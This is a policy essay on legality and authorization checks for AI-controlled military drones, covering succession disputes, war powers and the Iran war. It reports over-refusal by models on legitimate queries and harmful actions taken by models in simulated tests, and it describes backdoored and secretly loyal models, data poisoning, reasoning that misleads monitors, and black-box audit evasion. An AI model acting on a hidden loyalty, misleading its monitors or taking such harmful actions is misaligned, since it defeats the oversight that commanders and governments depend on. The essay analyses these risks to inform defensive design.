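Ten runs in 122, or about 8 percent, is not a good estimate of how often military AI would accept unlawful orders, because the tests told the models to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. Newer models seem to do better. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30 percent figure is hard to interpret because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

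Training models to stop whenever they doubt that a target is real or authorized would reduce such incidents but also raise r. Evidence in war is nearly always mixed, so the drones sent against the fleet might turn back because a radar picture looked slightly artificial.

### When the law itself is unclear

Unlike the orders discussed so far, some have no right answer for the model to find. Suppose a missile hits a cabinet meeting and the president is missing while an enemy fleet approaches. The vice-president claims the office, but a court case about her appointment is still open, and the speaker of parliament claims it too. The vice-president orders the drones to strike the fleet, and the speaker orders them to hold back while he negotiates. Both signatures pass the drones' checks. Refusing both orders favors the speaker, because the drones then hold back as he wanted while the fleet keeps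 coming.

All three of Forethought's ways of settling unclear cases have problems here. The drones could follow the intent of whoever wrote the succession rule, but the vice-president's own staff may have written the version in the drones' instructions.

If the drones instead act on a prediction of how the constitutional court would rule, the judges could take power themselves or give in to pressure from someone else. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with loyal AI systems and pressures the courts into allowing it. A model that accurately predicted those courts' rulings would allow it too. The predictions would also be least reliable when a country most needs them, because hardly any court has ruled on who succeeds a leader during an invasion.

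If the drones interpreted the law themselves, a plotter with a copy of the model could search for loopholes in private. The interpretation would also depend on a legal philosophy someone had to choose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the method of interpretation among the decisions designers must make. A model that keeps to the literal text might pick the vice-president, while one that looks to the law's purpose might pick the speaker, so whoever trained the model would have unknowingly decided the succession.

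Problems like these came up when more than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records several criticisms, including that an agent that always obeys the law resembles perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support. Such an agent would follow rules that officials have ignored for years. For example, an old law might require a month's public notice before the navy closes a shipping lane, and drones that obeyed it would let the enemy fleet through. O'Keefe and colleagues largely accept this criticism and reply that agents probably shouldn't obey many laws perfectly. That would lower r, but somebody would then have to decide how much illegality the drones should tolerate.

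Critics also doubted that anyone can test legal judgment well. Legal texts contain errors, judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions, and experts disagree about what makes a legal argument good. In response, the proceedings cite rapid progress on law school exams, where an OpenAI model earned at most a B in 2022 and a later one earned several A+ grades in 2025. These results make it more plausible that a model could handle ordinary legal questions about an order. They are less relevant to the case of the missing president, where even a model with perfect grades could only explain why the answer is uncertain.

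Supporters of the proposal also argue that law has an advantage over morality as a guide for machines, because courts and other bodies exist to resolve legal disagreements. But those bodies may take weeks, which is too long if the fleet arrives tomorrow. Kolt and colleagues mention a faster remedy from the law on agents such as employees, who must sometimes ask the person they work for to clarify an instruction. Drones could do this with most doubtful orders, but in the succession case they would first have to know whom to ask.

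A government can settle much of this in advance by writing a longer and clearer line of succession. It can also choose a default for any disputes that remain, such as continuing missions already approved but starting no new ones. If the right people had approved the strike on the fleet before the missile hit, the drones could carry it out while the politicians argued.

### What would make r small, and whether better models will do it

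The surest way to reduce r is to leave less to the model's judgment. Suppose, as before, that 95 percent of orders match a plan that lawyers have already approved, so simple software can check them without the model. If the model wrongly refuses 1 percent of the rest, r is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percent. That is half the rate in the example with 100,000 orders, even though the model is ten times as error-prone on the orders it checks.

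A low average refusal rate can still mean a large loss if the model tends to refuse the orders that matter most. Johns and colleagues warn that refusals tend to cluster in high-stakes situations. Suppose 1 order in 100 is worth 1,000 units and the model refuses 5 percent of such orders, while the other 99 are worth 1 unit each and it refuses 0.05 percent of them. The average refusal rate, r, is about 0.1 percent, and the average order is worth about 11 units. Multiplying these averages gives a loss of 0.011 units per order, but the actual loss is about 0.5 units, roughly 45 times as much. A government should therefore estimate r separately for each kind of mission.

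More capable models do not automatically refuse fewer legitimate requests. On the veterans' queries, Gemini 3 Flash answered 42.4 percent, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT 5.2 answered 4 percent, down from 12.5 percent for the older GPT 4.1. A Grok model answered 58 percent with reasoning off and 17 percent with it on. A developer that worries more about helping criminals than about frustrating soldiers may use a model's better judgment entirely to catch more bad requests.

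Developers can also train for the behaviour they want. Free Systems, the newsletter that published Hall's test, reports that Anthropic now uses the test in training and evaluation and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than earlier versions. A score means less once the developer has trained on the test, so Free Systems wants future scenarios kept secret. Getting better at resisting authoritarian requests could also leave r unchanged or raise it.

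A government could estimate r, at least in peacetime, by running the check alongside its normal command system for a while, with no power to block anything, and counting the legitimate orders it would have refused. If the check refused none of 3,000 typical orders, the government could be 95 percent confident that r was below 0.1 percent for orders like those. A force that receives 20,000 orders a day would receive 3,000 in under four hours. The government could not measure how well the check stops coups in the same way, because it would have to stage the coup orders itself, and a capable model might recognize the test. The trial would also include few orders like those given in a real war, when commanders are dead, reports conflict and the admiral needs something that no plan foresaw.

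## How checks expose a force to its enemy, and how they protect it

A peacetime trial also lacks an enemy who has studied the check and is trying to exploit it. A coup plotter needs the drones to act, for example to surround parliament, but a foreign enemy whose fleet is a day from the coast may win if the drones stay on the ground. A check that stops the drones whenever something looks wrong is therefore a good defence against the plotter, but a foreign enemy can benefit from triggering it.

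X, the formula's term for losses from this kind of exploitation, should leave out any harm the enemy could do just as easily to a force without checks. For example, destroying a headquarters hurts every force, so X includes only the extra harm from losing the approvers who worked there.

### How an enemy could use the check

Most obviously, an enemy can kill the people who approve orders, or cut them off. If two of three people must approve a large strike, an enemy who removes two of them stops it without attacking any drones. Putting approvers in different cities and approving missions in advance both help. But an enemy can also choose when to block approvals. An ordinary fault that blocks them for one day a year leaves the system working 99.7 percent of the time, and that day will probably be a quiet one, whereas an enemy would block them on the day its troops land.

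Forgery is harder to account for because only some forgeries count towards X. A forged order from the admiral doesn't count, because it would harm an unchecked force at least as much. A forged notice that the government has dismissed her does count, because only drones that consult a register of officeholders would then refuse her real orders. A false report that someone has stolen her key would have the same effect. If security officers cancel keys faster, an enemy gains less from stealing one but more from falsely reporting a theft.

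An enemy could also feed the drones false evidence. He might fake a broadcast in which a general announces that he has taken power, so that the drones treat the admiral's lawful order as part of a coup. Forethought describes plotters who deceive people in a similar way, by hacking the AI advice system that most officers use so that it tells them all at once that the coup already has broad support. A foreign enemy could spread the same story to paralyse a loyal force. On AXRP, Davidson said that a plotter could win with a tenth of an army's AI systems secretly loyal to him if the rest "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis. An invader would need only the inaction, without any secretly loyal systems.

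An enemy who has captured a drone can test false reports on it in private, and a report that fools it will probably fool every drone running the same AI model. Letting drones finish missions already approved, as they would in a disputed succession, would limit the damage. A plotter could exploit this exception only if he already had the approvals.

The shutdown device may be the most dangerous part, because it grounds the force whatever the AI model concludes. If one code stops all 3,000 drones, an enemy who obtains it at the right moment could win the battle with a single message. The government could instead give each group of 100 drones its own code, so that one stolen code would ground only 100. To stop a plotter with 1,000 drones, the government would have to send ten codes, which takes little extra time. But separate codes help only if the government doesn't keep them all in the same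 place.

### A stolen credential

Suppose an enemy steals the device an admiral uses to sign orders, and nobody notices for an hour. Even a fully obedient force would presumably put a password on its drones, so the fair comparison is between a force with checks and one without, both of which accept the stolen credential.

In the fully obedient force, the thief commands all 3,000 drones. He can crash them into the sea or make them attack their own harbours. He may also be able to change the password and lock the real admiral out.

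In the force with checks, the admiral can commit 300 drones inside the combat zone on her own authority, and two of three approvers must agree to anything larger. The thief gets the 300, but needs two approvers for the other 2,700. With the earlier 2.8 percent chance that enough of them are corruptible, the expected number of drones he controls is

300 + 0.028 × 2,700 ≈ 376.

Honest approvers might also grant a request because it seems to come from the admiral. If the thief got the approvals one time in five, by whatever means, he would control 840 drones on average, still less than a third of the force.

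The limit of 300 doesn't help if the thief only wants the drones to do nothing. Designers worried about coups will check orders to attack much more closely than orders to wait. If the admiral alone can call off an approved strike, so can the thief. The government could require a second approval for cancelling a large mission, but then the admiral couldn't immediately halt a strike that was going wrong.

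The same limits apply if the enemy bribes the admiral instead of robbing her. Her signature would be genuine, but she still couldn't send more than 300 drones alone.

Checks also make captured equipment less useful. If a drone's permission expires after 72 hours and covers only one area of sea, a captor can't easily send it back against its owner, just as a thief can't easily use a bomb that has a permissive action link. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes a similar protection for a trained model. It asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, but this does not require Claude to obey whoever gains control of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A captor with good engineers could probably remove this protection by retraining the model, much as FitzGerald and colleagues removed refusals from theirs, so it might last through a battle but not a long war.

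A rival with a fully obedient force would be exposed to all these attacks, and a country at war with it could try to take over its drones. The formula leaves out this advantage because it compares a country's force only with the same force without checks. The advantage may be small in practice, because a ruler who fears his generals will limit what each of them can order. An attacker would then have to steal the ruler's own credential.

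### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty in an AI model could last much longer than a thief's control of the drones, which ends when someone cancels the key. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider foreign states the most likely to tamper with AI models, because they have the money, the hackers and the ability to recruit insiders. Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not yet capable enough to scheme persistently for someone in secret. A simpler *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave when it detects a particular signal, is already feasible. One of their examples is a drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield and then fails to attack.

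An authorization check would not catch this drone, because the check can't make a model fight. It can stop a model from attacking its own side without a valid order, as long as software separate from the model runs the check.

Checks might even hide sabotage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns that a backdoor could cause an agent to refuse to carry out a strike. In a fully obedient force, any refusal is plainly a fault, but in a force with checks it could pass for an ordinary error in applying them. Suppose that a drone force receives 20,000 orders a day and wrongly refuses about 20 of them. If a backdoor caused five more refusals a day, they would be hard to spot, because the daily count would often vary by that much anyway. Over a month they would add 150 to an expected 600, and an engineer would notice, since chance alone rarely shifts the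 monthly total by more than 50. A clever enemy would therefore save the refusals for one battle.

The evidence on how easily someone could plant a loyalty comes from experiments, most of them on fairly small models. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which about 250 malicious documents could put a backdoor in models of several sizes. But they point out that an outsider who plants documents on the internet can't control whether they survive a company's filters or have the intended effect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 test models with planted tendencies, one of which was to subtly favour Russian interests in policy analysis. Only 7 of the 13 showed their tendency both in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an unaltered model. An enemy could hardly plan an invasion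 around a backdoor that might not work, though a state's engineers might make one more reliable.

Finding a planted loyalty is also difficult. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician only in narrow circumstances. Auditors who could test a model only through its answers never found the loyalty unless they knew which politician it served. Even when they knew the name, no method of questioning exposed it in more than 17 percent of attempts. These results are evidence against the view in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note from four months earlier, that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty. Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor picked out planted examples even when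 they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as the share fell.

Auditors can more easily detect a model's secret loyalty if they know the name of the person it is loyal to, so they could work through a list of suspects. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, such as senior officials in hostile states and the heads of AI companies. But an enemy who knew about the list could make the model loyal to someone who isn't on it, such as an obscure colonel.

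Forethought's note proposes that AI companies conduct audits, prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. Forethought suspected that companies were doing only the audits at the time. These measures would add no delay in battle, because companies would take them beforehand. A government that wanted fully obedient drones would need these measures just as much, since a backdoor can disable an obedient drone too.

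Discovering a hidden loyalty in an AI model could itself do great damage. In a scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, researchers learn that a widely used coding model has been planting security flaws for nine months, and nobody can tell which of its code is safe. If one model flew all of a country's drones and auditors found a backdoor in it, commanders might have to ground every drone. An enemy might also get the drones grounded by spreading a convincing rumour of a backdoor.

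### Several suppliers

If a state buys AI from several companies, the LessWrong post argues, a single attacker is unlikely to penetrate all of them, so some of the drones would probably keep flying. Davidson's idea of a robot that a second company's system can shut down would build this protection into each machine.

It works much better against some attacks than others. Suppose each system has an independent 5 percent chance of being secretly loyal to the enemy.

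| Design | Chance that the enemy can turn the drone on its own side | Chance that the enemy can stop it from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 5% | 5% |
| One system steers, another can shut it down | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three systems, any two of which can act | 0.7% | 0.7% |

With Davidson's design, the drone attacks its own side only if both systems are disloyal, so the risk falls to 0.25% (0.05²). But either system can keep the drone from fighting, and the chance that at least one is disloyal is 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). The design is therefore better suited to preventing a coup than to repelling an invasion. A third system makes both risks small, if the drone can carry the extra computing hardware and the country can find a third company that is good enough.

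It may be hard to find an equally capable company to check the leading company's models. According to the LessWrong post, one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest.

A simpler arrangement is to divide the drones among suppliers, but this exposes some of them to an enemy who can subvert only the weakest supplier. Suppose an enemy has a 1 percent chance of subverting each of the two best companies and a 10 percent chance of subverting the third. If the best company supplies all 3,000 drones, the expected loss is 30 drones. If each company supplies 1,000, the expected loss rises to 120, and the chance that the enemy gets at least some drones rises from 1 percent to about 12 percent. But the chance that he gets all of them falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. A country that could survive losing 1,000 drones but not 3,000 should probably divide them, as long as a subverted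 drone can't compromise the others over a shared network.

A very capable model might also persuade the others to join it. If the shutdown system reads the steering system's explanations, a clever false one may mislead it. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5's written reasoning would have misled a newer monitor makes this more plausible, although Mythos 5 was not trying to recruit anyone. Designers could give the shutdown system the order and the sensor readings but no messages from the steering system. The experiments described here did not test whether one model could still persuade another.

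An attacker could also target the monitor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. It recommends that governments get their testing tools and the models they test from different sources.

### When the protection outweighs the exposure

B exceeds X when the check prevents more harm from hijacking than it makes possible in other ways. Suppose the enemy has a 10 percent chance of stealing the credential. Without checks, a successful theft would give him 3,000 drones, an expected loss of 300. With checks, it would give him 840 on the more pessimistic estimate, an expected loss of 84. So B is 300 − 84 = 216 drones.

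Now suppose that the check includes a single shutdown code for the whole force, and that the enemy has a 5 percent chance of getting the code. If grounding a drone at the decisive moment is half as bad as handing it to the enemy, X is 0.05 × 3,000 × 0.5 = 75 drones, and B is nearly three times as large. But if the enemy's chance of getting the code is above 14.4 percent, X is larger than B, and the check makes the country less safe from its enemy. With a separate code for each group of 100 drones, even an enemy certain to steal one code would add only 50 drones to X.

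The result also depends on the enemy. If he has excellent spies and hackers, B is large because he would often hijack an unchecked force. X is large when he is poor at hacking but has plenty of missiles and jammers, since he can easily kill or isolate approvers. There are no real values for either term from any war yet. Even when B exceeds X, the check makes the country stronger only if the difference is greater than the losses from delay, broken links and wrongful refusals.

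### Whether checks let a government delegate more

Checks might also change how large a force the government is willing to build, which the formula does not include. A leader who fears that AI drones could obey a usurper may buy fewer of them or insist that a human approve every shot. If checks removed that fear, the country could gain more from the extra drones than it lost through the checks. For example, if checks made each drone 2 percent less effective, a government that would have fielded 1,000 drones without checks would need only 1,021 with them to be as strong.

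The argument that checks would lead militaries to delegate more to AI is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Foundation for American Innovation asserts that each gain in speed and reliability leads the military to delegate more, but it gives no data, and a usurper might still be able to control a reliable drone. On AXRP, Filan suggested that the head of an AI company who wanted to stage a coup might hesitate to push his AI into the military if he feared that it had goals of its own. Davidson agreed that this offered some hope, but he expected companies to spread their AI widely anyway because they wouldn't worry enough. If governments worry as little, distrust of AI isn't limiting their delegation much, and checks would do little to increase it. Hegseth's memorandum suggests that he isn't waiting for better checks.

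War could weaken the effect further. Forethought expects that a military facing defeat might prefer badly vetted AI to losing, so fear of losing control would mostly restrain governments in peacetime. Peacetime restraint could still matter in a short war, because a country has to fight it with the drones it already has.

The effect of a check also depends heavily on whom it restrains. A president may give more power to drones that would refuse a rogue general, but less to drones that might refuse the president. A legislature, by contrast, might fund a large drone force only if the drones would refuse an unlawful order from the president.

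## When a rule about authority also limits what can be done to an enemy

The most consequential unlawful order a president could give a drone force may be to start a war that the legislature has not approved. Drones that refused it would be applying their check correctly, but the country would still forgo an attack that might have succeeded. The formula for how much a check weakens a country counts only legitimate orders, so it omits this loss. Better engineering can't prevent the loss, because it results from a correct refusal rather than from delay, jamming or a wrongful refusal.

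### Who may start a war

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Duke University's *Without a Congressional declaration of war* (2026) recounts that the framers first considered giving Congress the power to "make" war, but worried that a legislature might respond too slowly to a sudden attack. A president can therefore repel an invasion without waiting for a vote. Presidents and Congress have long disagreed about what else a president can do alone.

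In 1973, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. Under it, a president may send forces into hostilities only if Congress has declared war or authorized force by statute, or after an attack on the United States or its forces. He must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw the forces within 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days if needed for a safe exit. The deadline applies even if Congress never votes. The Resolution also let the two houses order a withdrawal without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision cast serious doubt on that power. To be sure that an order to withdraw binds him, Congress now needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

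Engineers could fairly easily build the requirement for a vote into a drone force. Officers of both houses would sign a record of the vote, and without that record the drones could attack only a country that had attacked first. This rule is an authorization check, because the same attack becomes permissible as soon as Congress approves it. Until then, it acts as a conduct limit that forbids striking first. Read literally, the rule would even stop the admiral from attacking an invading fleet that is a day from the coast and has not yet fired.

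The war with Iran gives an idea of what such a rule could cost. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026, without a vote of Congress. They reportedly adjusted their plans to hit a meeting of senior Iranian leaders in Tehran, according to the legal scholar Scott Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*. The strike killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and more than 40 senior security officials. Iran's leaders would hardly have held that meeting if Congress had spent the previous week debating whether to attack. (Israel seems to have done most of the direct targeting of leaders, so a refusal by American drones might not have saved them.)

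Congress can authorize an attack without revealing its date. It authorized force against Iraq in October 2002, five months before the invasion, and it could have authorized an attack on Iran in case negotiations failed. Iran already had reason to expect an attack, because the United States had just completed one of its largest military build-ups in the region in recent memory. A vote would still have made Iran's leaders more careful, but the attackers would have kept some element of surprise.

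A vote can also stop a war that would leave the country weaker. In a hypothetical case, a president wants to launch five attacks. Four would each be worth 100 units if launched by surprise but only 40 after a public debate, and the fifth would start a war that loses the country 400. If the legislature approves the four and rejects the fifth, the country gains 160 units with the vote and nothing without it. If the bad war would have lost the country less than 240 units, the country would have done better without the vote. Legislators also make mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

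### Whose reading of the law?

Whether drones should have refused to attack Iran depends on an unsettled legal dispute. President Trump relied on his own constitutional authority. Government lawyers under recent presidents of both parties have held that a president may use force alone if it serves important national interests and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" fall short of a war in the constitutional sense. In their opinion on the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, the Trump administration's lawyers set a high threshold for such a war and looked mainly at the danger to American troops, which is lower in an air campaign. According to Duke University's post, the law did not bar the attack, and Congress has declared war only eleven times in the country's history. The Jerusalem Post reports that the State Department's top lawyer called the bombing self-defence and the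 continuation of an existing conflict.

Critics answer that the war violated the Constitution from the start (Just Security, *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, 2026). Anderson thinks the attack is hard to justify even under the executive's own test. Earlier legal opinions also considered whether an operation was defensive, and Trump called this one "massive and ongoing". When the 60 days ran out on May 1, Trump told Congress that hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on April 7. Just Security replies that the United States was still blockading Iran's ports, which is an act of war, and that the US Navy had fired on an Iranian ship on April 19.

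Congress then objected without stopping the war. On June 23 the Senate voted 50 to 48 to halt it, on the tenth attempt (ABC13 Houston, *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution*, 2026). The House had already passed the measure, so this was the first time both houses had agreed to direct a president to withdraw forces from hostilities since they adopted the War Powers Resolution in 1973 (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026). The White House said the vote had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). In July Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted (CBS News, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*, 2026). The war was still going on in late November, when Anderson (2026) wrote in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*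 that even the large new Democratic majorities would fall far short of the votes needed to override a veto.

An AI system that had to obey the law on starting wars would have had to choose whose interpretation to follow. It might have followed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive branch considers binding, according to Just Security. It would then probably have attacked on February 28, and the check would not have hampered the military. If it had required a vote by Congress, it would have refused to attack. Predicting a court's ruling would have helped little, because courts have never set limits in this area, as Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* points out.

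*Law-Following AI* recognizes this difficulty, noting that many rules that bind the executive will probably never come before a court. It also asks whether a statute could make the government's AI reject the president's interpretation of the law without intruding on his constitutional authority. Some of these interpretations are not public. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Kelly (2026), senators asked the administration to release its legal opinion that the hostilities had ended. If drones followed opinions like that one, Congress could not know what the check on them would allow.

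Even when Congress votes to authorize force, the limits can be unclear. It has authorized presidents to use "necessary and appropriate force", and the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a book on national security AI, warns that engineers will struggle to capture what Congress meant by such broad language. During Trump's first term, officials suggested that the 2001 law against those behind the September 11 attacks might cover a war with Iran, because Iran had dealt with some members of al-Qaeda. Few people found this convincing, but a drone programmed with the text of that law would have had to accept or reject that interpretation.

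AI weapons may also make it easier for a president to avoid a vote in Congress. In 2025 the United States bombed boats that it accused of smuggling drugs, mostly with unmanned aircraft. Just Security reports that an official argued the strikes were not "hostilities" because the boats' crews could not endanger Americans. By that reasoning, a president could fight a foreign war entirely with drones without Congress's approval, as long as the enemy couldn't reach the people launching them. Drones that would not operate without a vote would close this loophole, but they would also block operations that presidents now carry out alone.

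The same software would not limit attacks in this way in a country where one leader may decide alone. A British prime minister can legally order an attack without a vote in Parliament. Governments have often held one since 2003, but Theresa May did not before joining the strikes on Syria in 2018. British drones with a perfect authorization check would have confirmed that her government had given the order, then attacked. A dictator's drones would do the same. A country that requires a vote is therefore at some disadvantage in launching surprise attacks, and an AI that enforces the requirement makes the disadvantage harder to avoid.

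Any exception for self-defence creates a different problem. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, warn that automated defences could in effect let a machine start a war, for example if two countries' underwater drones reacted to each other and the clash escalated. A government could let its drones shoot down whatever is attacking them but require approval before they strike the country that sent it. Whoever approves the strike might still act on false information. According to the Miller Center excerpt, Congress gave President Johnson open-ended authority to use force after the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers.

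### Which laws should count

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules limit conduct whoever gives the order, so an admiral may not sink a working hospital ship even if the whole legislature tells her to. They also become part of the authorization check, because in a state that accepts the law of war, nobody has the power to order a war crime. Drones told only to refuse unlawful orders would therefore refuse both to surround parliament and to sink the hospital ship.

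Designers can separate these two refusals only by choosing which laws the AI must follow. *Law-Following AI* puts foundational laws first but leaves most of that choice open. If the AI followed American criminal law, leaving out the law of war would require an exemption, because Congress made many war crimes federal crimes in 1996.

A narrow rule might only forbid the drones from helping to overturn the constitutional order, while a broad one might require them to obey all applicable law.

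| Order | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Surround parliament to stop a vote | Refuse | Refuse |
| Strike the warships of an invading fleet | Obey | Obey |
| Sink the fleet's hospital ship | Obey | Refuse |
| Cross a neutral country's airspace to reach the fleet | Obey | Refuse |
| Kill an opposition candidate | Unclear | Refuse |
| Attack a country without a legally required vote | Unclear | Refuse |

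The narrow rule barely limits what a country can do to foreign enemies, but it may fail to stop serious abuses at home. In O'Keefe and colleagues' story, the president has a rival's campaign bus hacked but leaves the courts and the election in place, so an AI might not recognize that she is overturning anything. Designers could add crimes against the country's own citizens to the narrow rule, which would protect the candidate but not the hospital ship. The rule would still limit the military very little, but the drones would commit atrocities on command as long as the victims were foreign. A model trained to do that abroad might not reliably refuse to do it at home.

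Under the broad rule, designers would have to decide whether to include the law on when states may go to war. The UN Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. Most authorities think a state may also act against an imminent attack, but they disagree about what counts as imminent. According to Anderson, the United States considers factors such as whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern, while much of the international community is stricter. A model trained on American legal opinions could therefore classify a strike as lawful when one trained on the rulings of the International Court of Justice would classify it as unlawful. The US executive branch also holds that the Charter doesn't limit the president's authority under domestic law, so leaving the Charter out would match that view.

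Obeying international law can also bring military advantages. Britain reportedly refused to let the United States use its bases for the attack on Iran because it believed the attack was probably illegal. It later agreed to help defend against Iranian attacks. A country that needs foreign bases may therefore lose more by ignoring these laws than by obeying them. Allies' approval matters less to a country defending its own coast.

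The broad rule also gives judges more influence over a war. *Law-Following AI* raises the possibility that one district court judge could change how every law-following AI interprets a law. In wartime, a mistaken ruling might make the whole drone force refuse a type of attack overnight. The article suggests sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random nationwide. This would make an eccentric ruling less likely, but the military might have to wait longer for an answer.

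### A human behind every shot

A ban on fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person approving each target, is a conduct limit because it rules out a way of fighting, whoever gives the order. But one reason for the ban concerns authority. *All Lawful Use*, a blog post by anonymous guest writers on Astral Codex Ten, was published after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for these weapons. It argues for keeping people involved partly because machines can make inexplicable mistakes, but more because soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot protesters or help with a coup, and may even arrest the leader who gave the order. Leaders who fear this may never give such an order.

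US policy does not ban these weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and as Astral Codex Ten points out, the department that wants to use the weapon decides what the term means.

A real ban could slow a force considerably. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to check each target and the admiral sends 200 drones against 200 targets. One operator would need 100 minutes, and 20 operators would need five. If the enemy jammed the link to the operators, the attack would stop. The ban would do even more harm in missile defence, where the guest writers accept that some fully autonomous weapons are already appropriate.

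In return, a plotter who wanted to use the 200 drones against a crowd would need 20 willing operators, or one willing to work for 100 minutes. The protection comes mainly from the number of people who must cooperate and the time in which they could change their minds. If one operator could approve the whole attack at once, the plotter would need only that person, even though a human would still be in charge.

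Requiring several people to approve each mission as a whole could provide much of the same protection without the ban, since the drones could then choose their own targets. But the approvers would not see each target. If a plotter deceived them with a false report, they might approve an attack that an operator watching the video would refuse. A model on the drones could check for unarmed civilians, but a mistake in the model would affect all 200 at once.

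The government could also appoint observers who can stop the attack but don't have to approve each shot. Like a court that can only object, they would offer less protection than people whose approval the drones needed, because a plotter could cut the observers' link to the drones. Neither approvers nor observers could arrest a leader, as soldiers can, unless loyal troops were there to help.

But human approval may protect less than its supporters expect. Erskine and Miller describe automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow a computer's recommendations. An operator who has accepted 500 correct targets may accept the next without looking closely, even if it is a crowd of protesters.

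Other safeguards could probably do much of what operators do to prevent a coup, while weakening the military less. They would not address the worry about inexplicable mistakes, which might justify keeping operators even in a country with no fear of a coup. The guest writers also think that no good system of checks for autonomous weapons exists yet, and that the first safeguards might have to go beyond current law. A ban on these weapons could fill the gap until a good system exists, but it would put the country at a greater military disadvantage as rivals fielded better ones.

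### When human soldiers already have the same limits

A defender of these rules can reply that most of them already apply to human soldiers. American soldiers may not attack hospital ships, and they have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, as *Law-Following AI* notes. If AI drones refuse only what a lawful human force would refuse, replacing today's soldiers with them adds no new limit. But the drones would still be more limited than the fully obedient ones the country could build instead.

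Even the comparison with today's army assumes that people obey the rules, and they often don't. Presidents have repeatedly bent the 60-day limit. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, lists disputed operations under Reagan, Clinton, Obama and Biden, and says that each administration read the law narrowly enough to continue. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", although the Office of Legal Counsel disagreed. Other presidents have treated a long conflict as a series of separate incidents, each with its own 60 days. According to Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, Trump's argument about the ceasefire builds on this record of presidential opportunism.

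The House committee's 1973 report on the War Powers Resolution defined hostilities to include a confrontation in which nobody had fired, as long as there was a clear danger of armed conflict. If drones built to apply that definition had been enforcing the blockade of Iran, they would have stopped at the deadline. The written law would be the same, but the United States would lose the option to continue past the deadline, which it has had in practice for decades.

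Obeying the law of war more strictly weakens a force only to the extent that breaking it would have helped. Suppose the law forbids 2 percent of the attacks that commanders want to make, and half of these would help win the war. A force that always follows the law then gives up helpful attacks equal to 1 percent of those commanders want, compared with a force that obeys every order. If human soldiers carry out a quarter of the forbidden attacks anyway, and these are as likely to help as the rest, the law-following force gives up only 0.25 percent compared with them. The loss would be smaller still if soldiers mostly broke the law out of anger or fear, since such violations often have no military purpose.

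The drones could instead follow a standard closer to the one for soldiers. Soldiers normally presume that an order is lawful and must refuse only when it is clearly illegal. They don't usually have to decide whether the war itself is legal. Drones with this standard would attack Iran on the president's order but would refuse to fire on a hospital, so the standard would add few limits that a human force doesn't already have. But if a president had a plausible legal opinion for sending the drones against protesters, they might obey, while some human soldiers would refuse that order whatever the lawyers said.

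A government that finds the written rules too strict for war can try to change them. Congress could extend the 60-day limit or authorize certain responses in advance. The change would be public, so voters could object to it, and it would apply to every later president. But *Law-Following AI* also argues that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve, and a legislature may not be able to change a law in the middle of a war. Until it does, drones that strictly follow the law could be at a disadvantage against an enemy that still bends the same rules, even if both countries bent them equally when people did the fighting.

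## When the enemy, or the supposed enemy, is inside the country

A government could keep nearly all its options abroad by restricting its drones only at home. Forethought tentatively proposes a "hard line against AI weapons firing on domestic citizens", under which fully autonomous weapons could operate only in foreign countries, or at home against invaders and hostile AI systems. Read literally, this would bar them from the high seas, where an invading fleet spends most of its voyage, but one more line in the rule could fix that.

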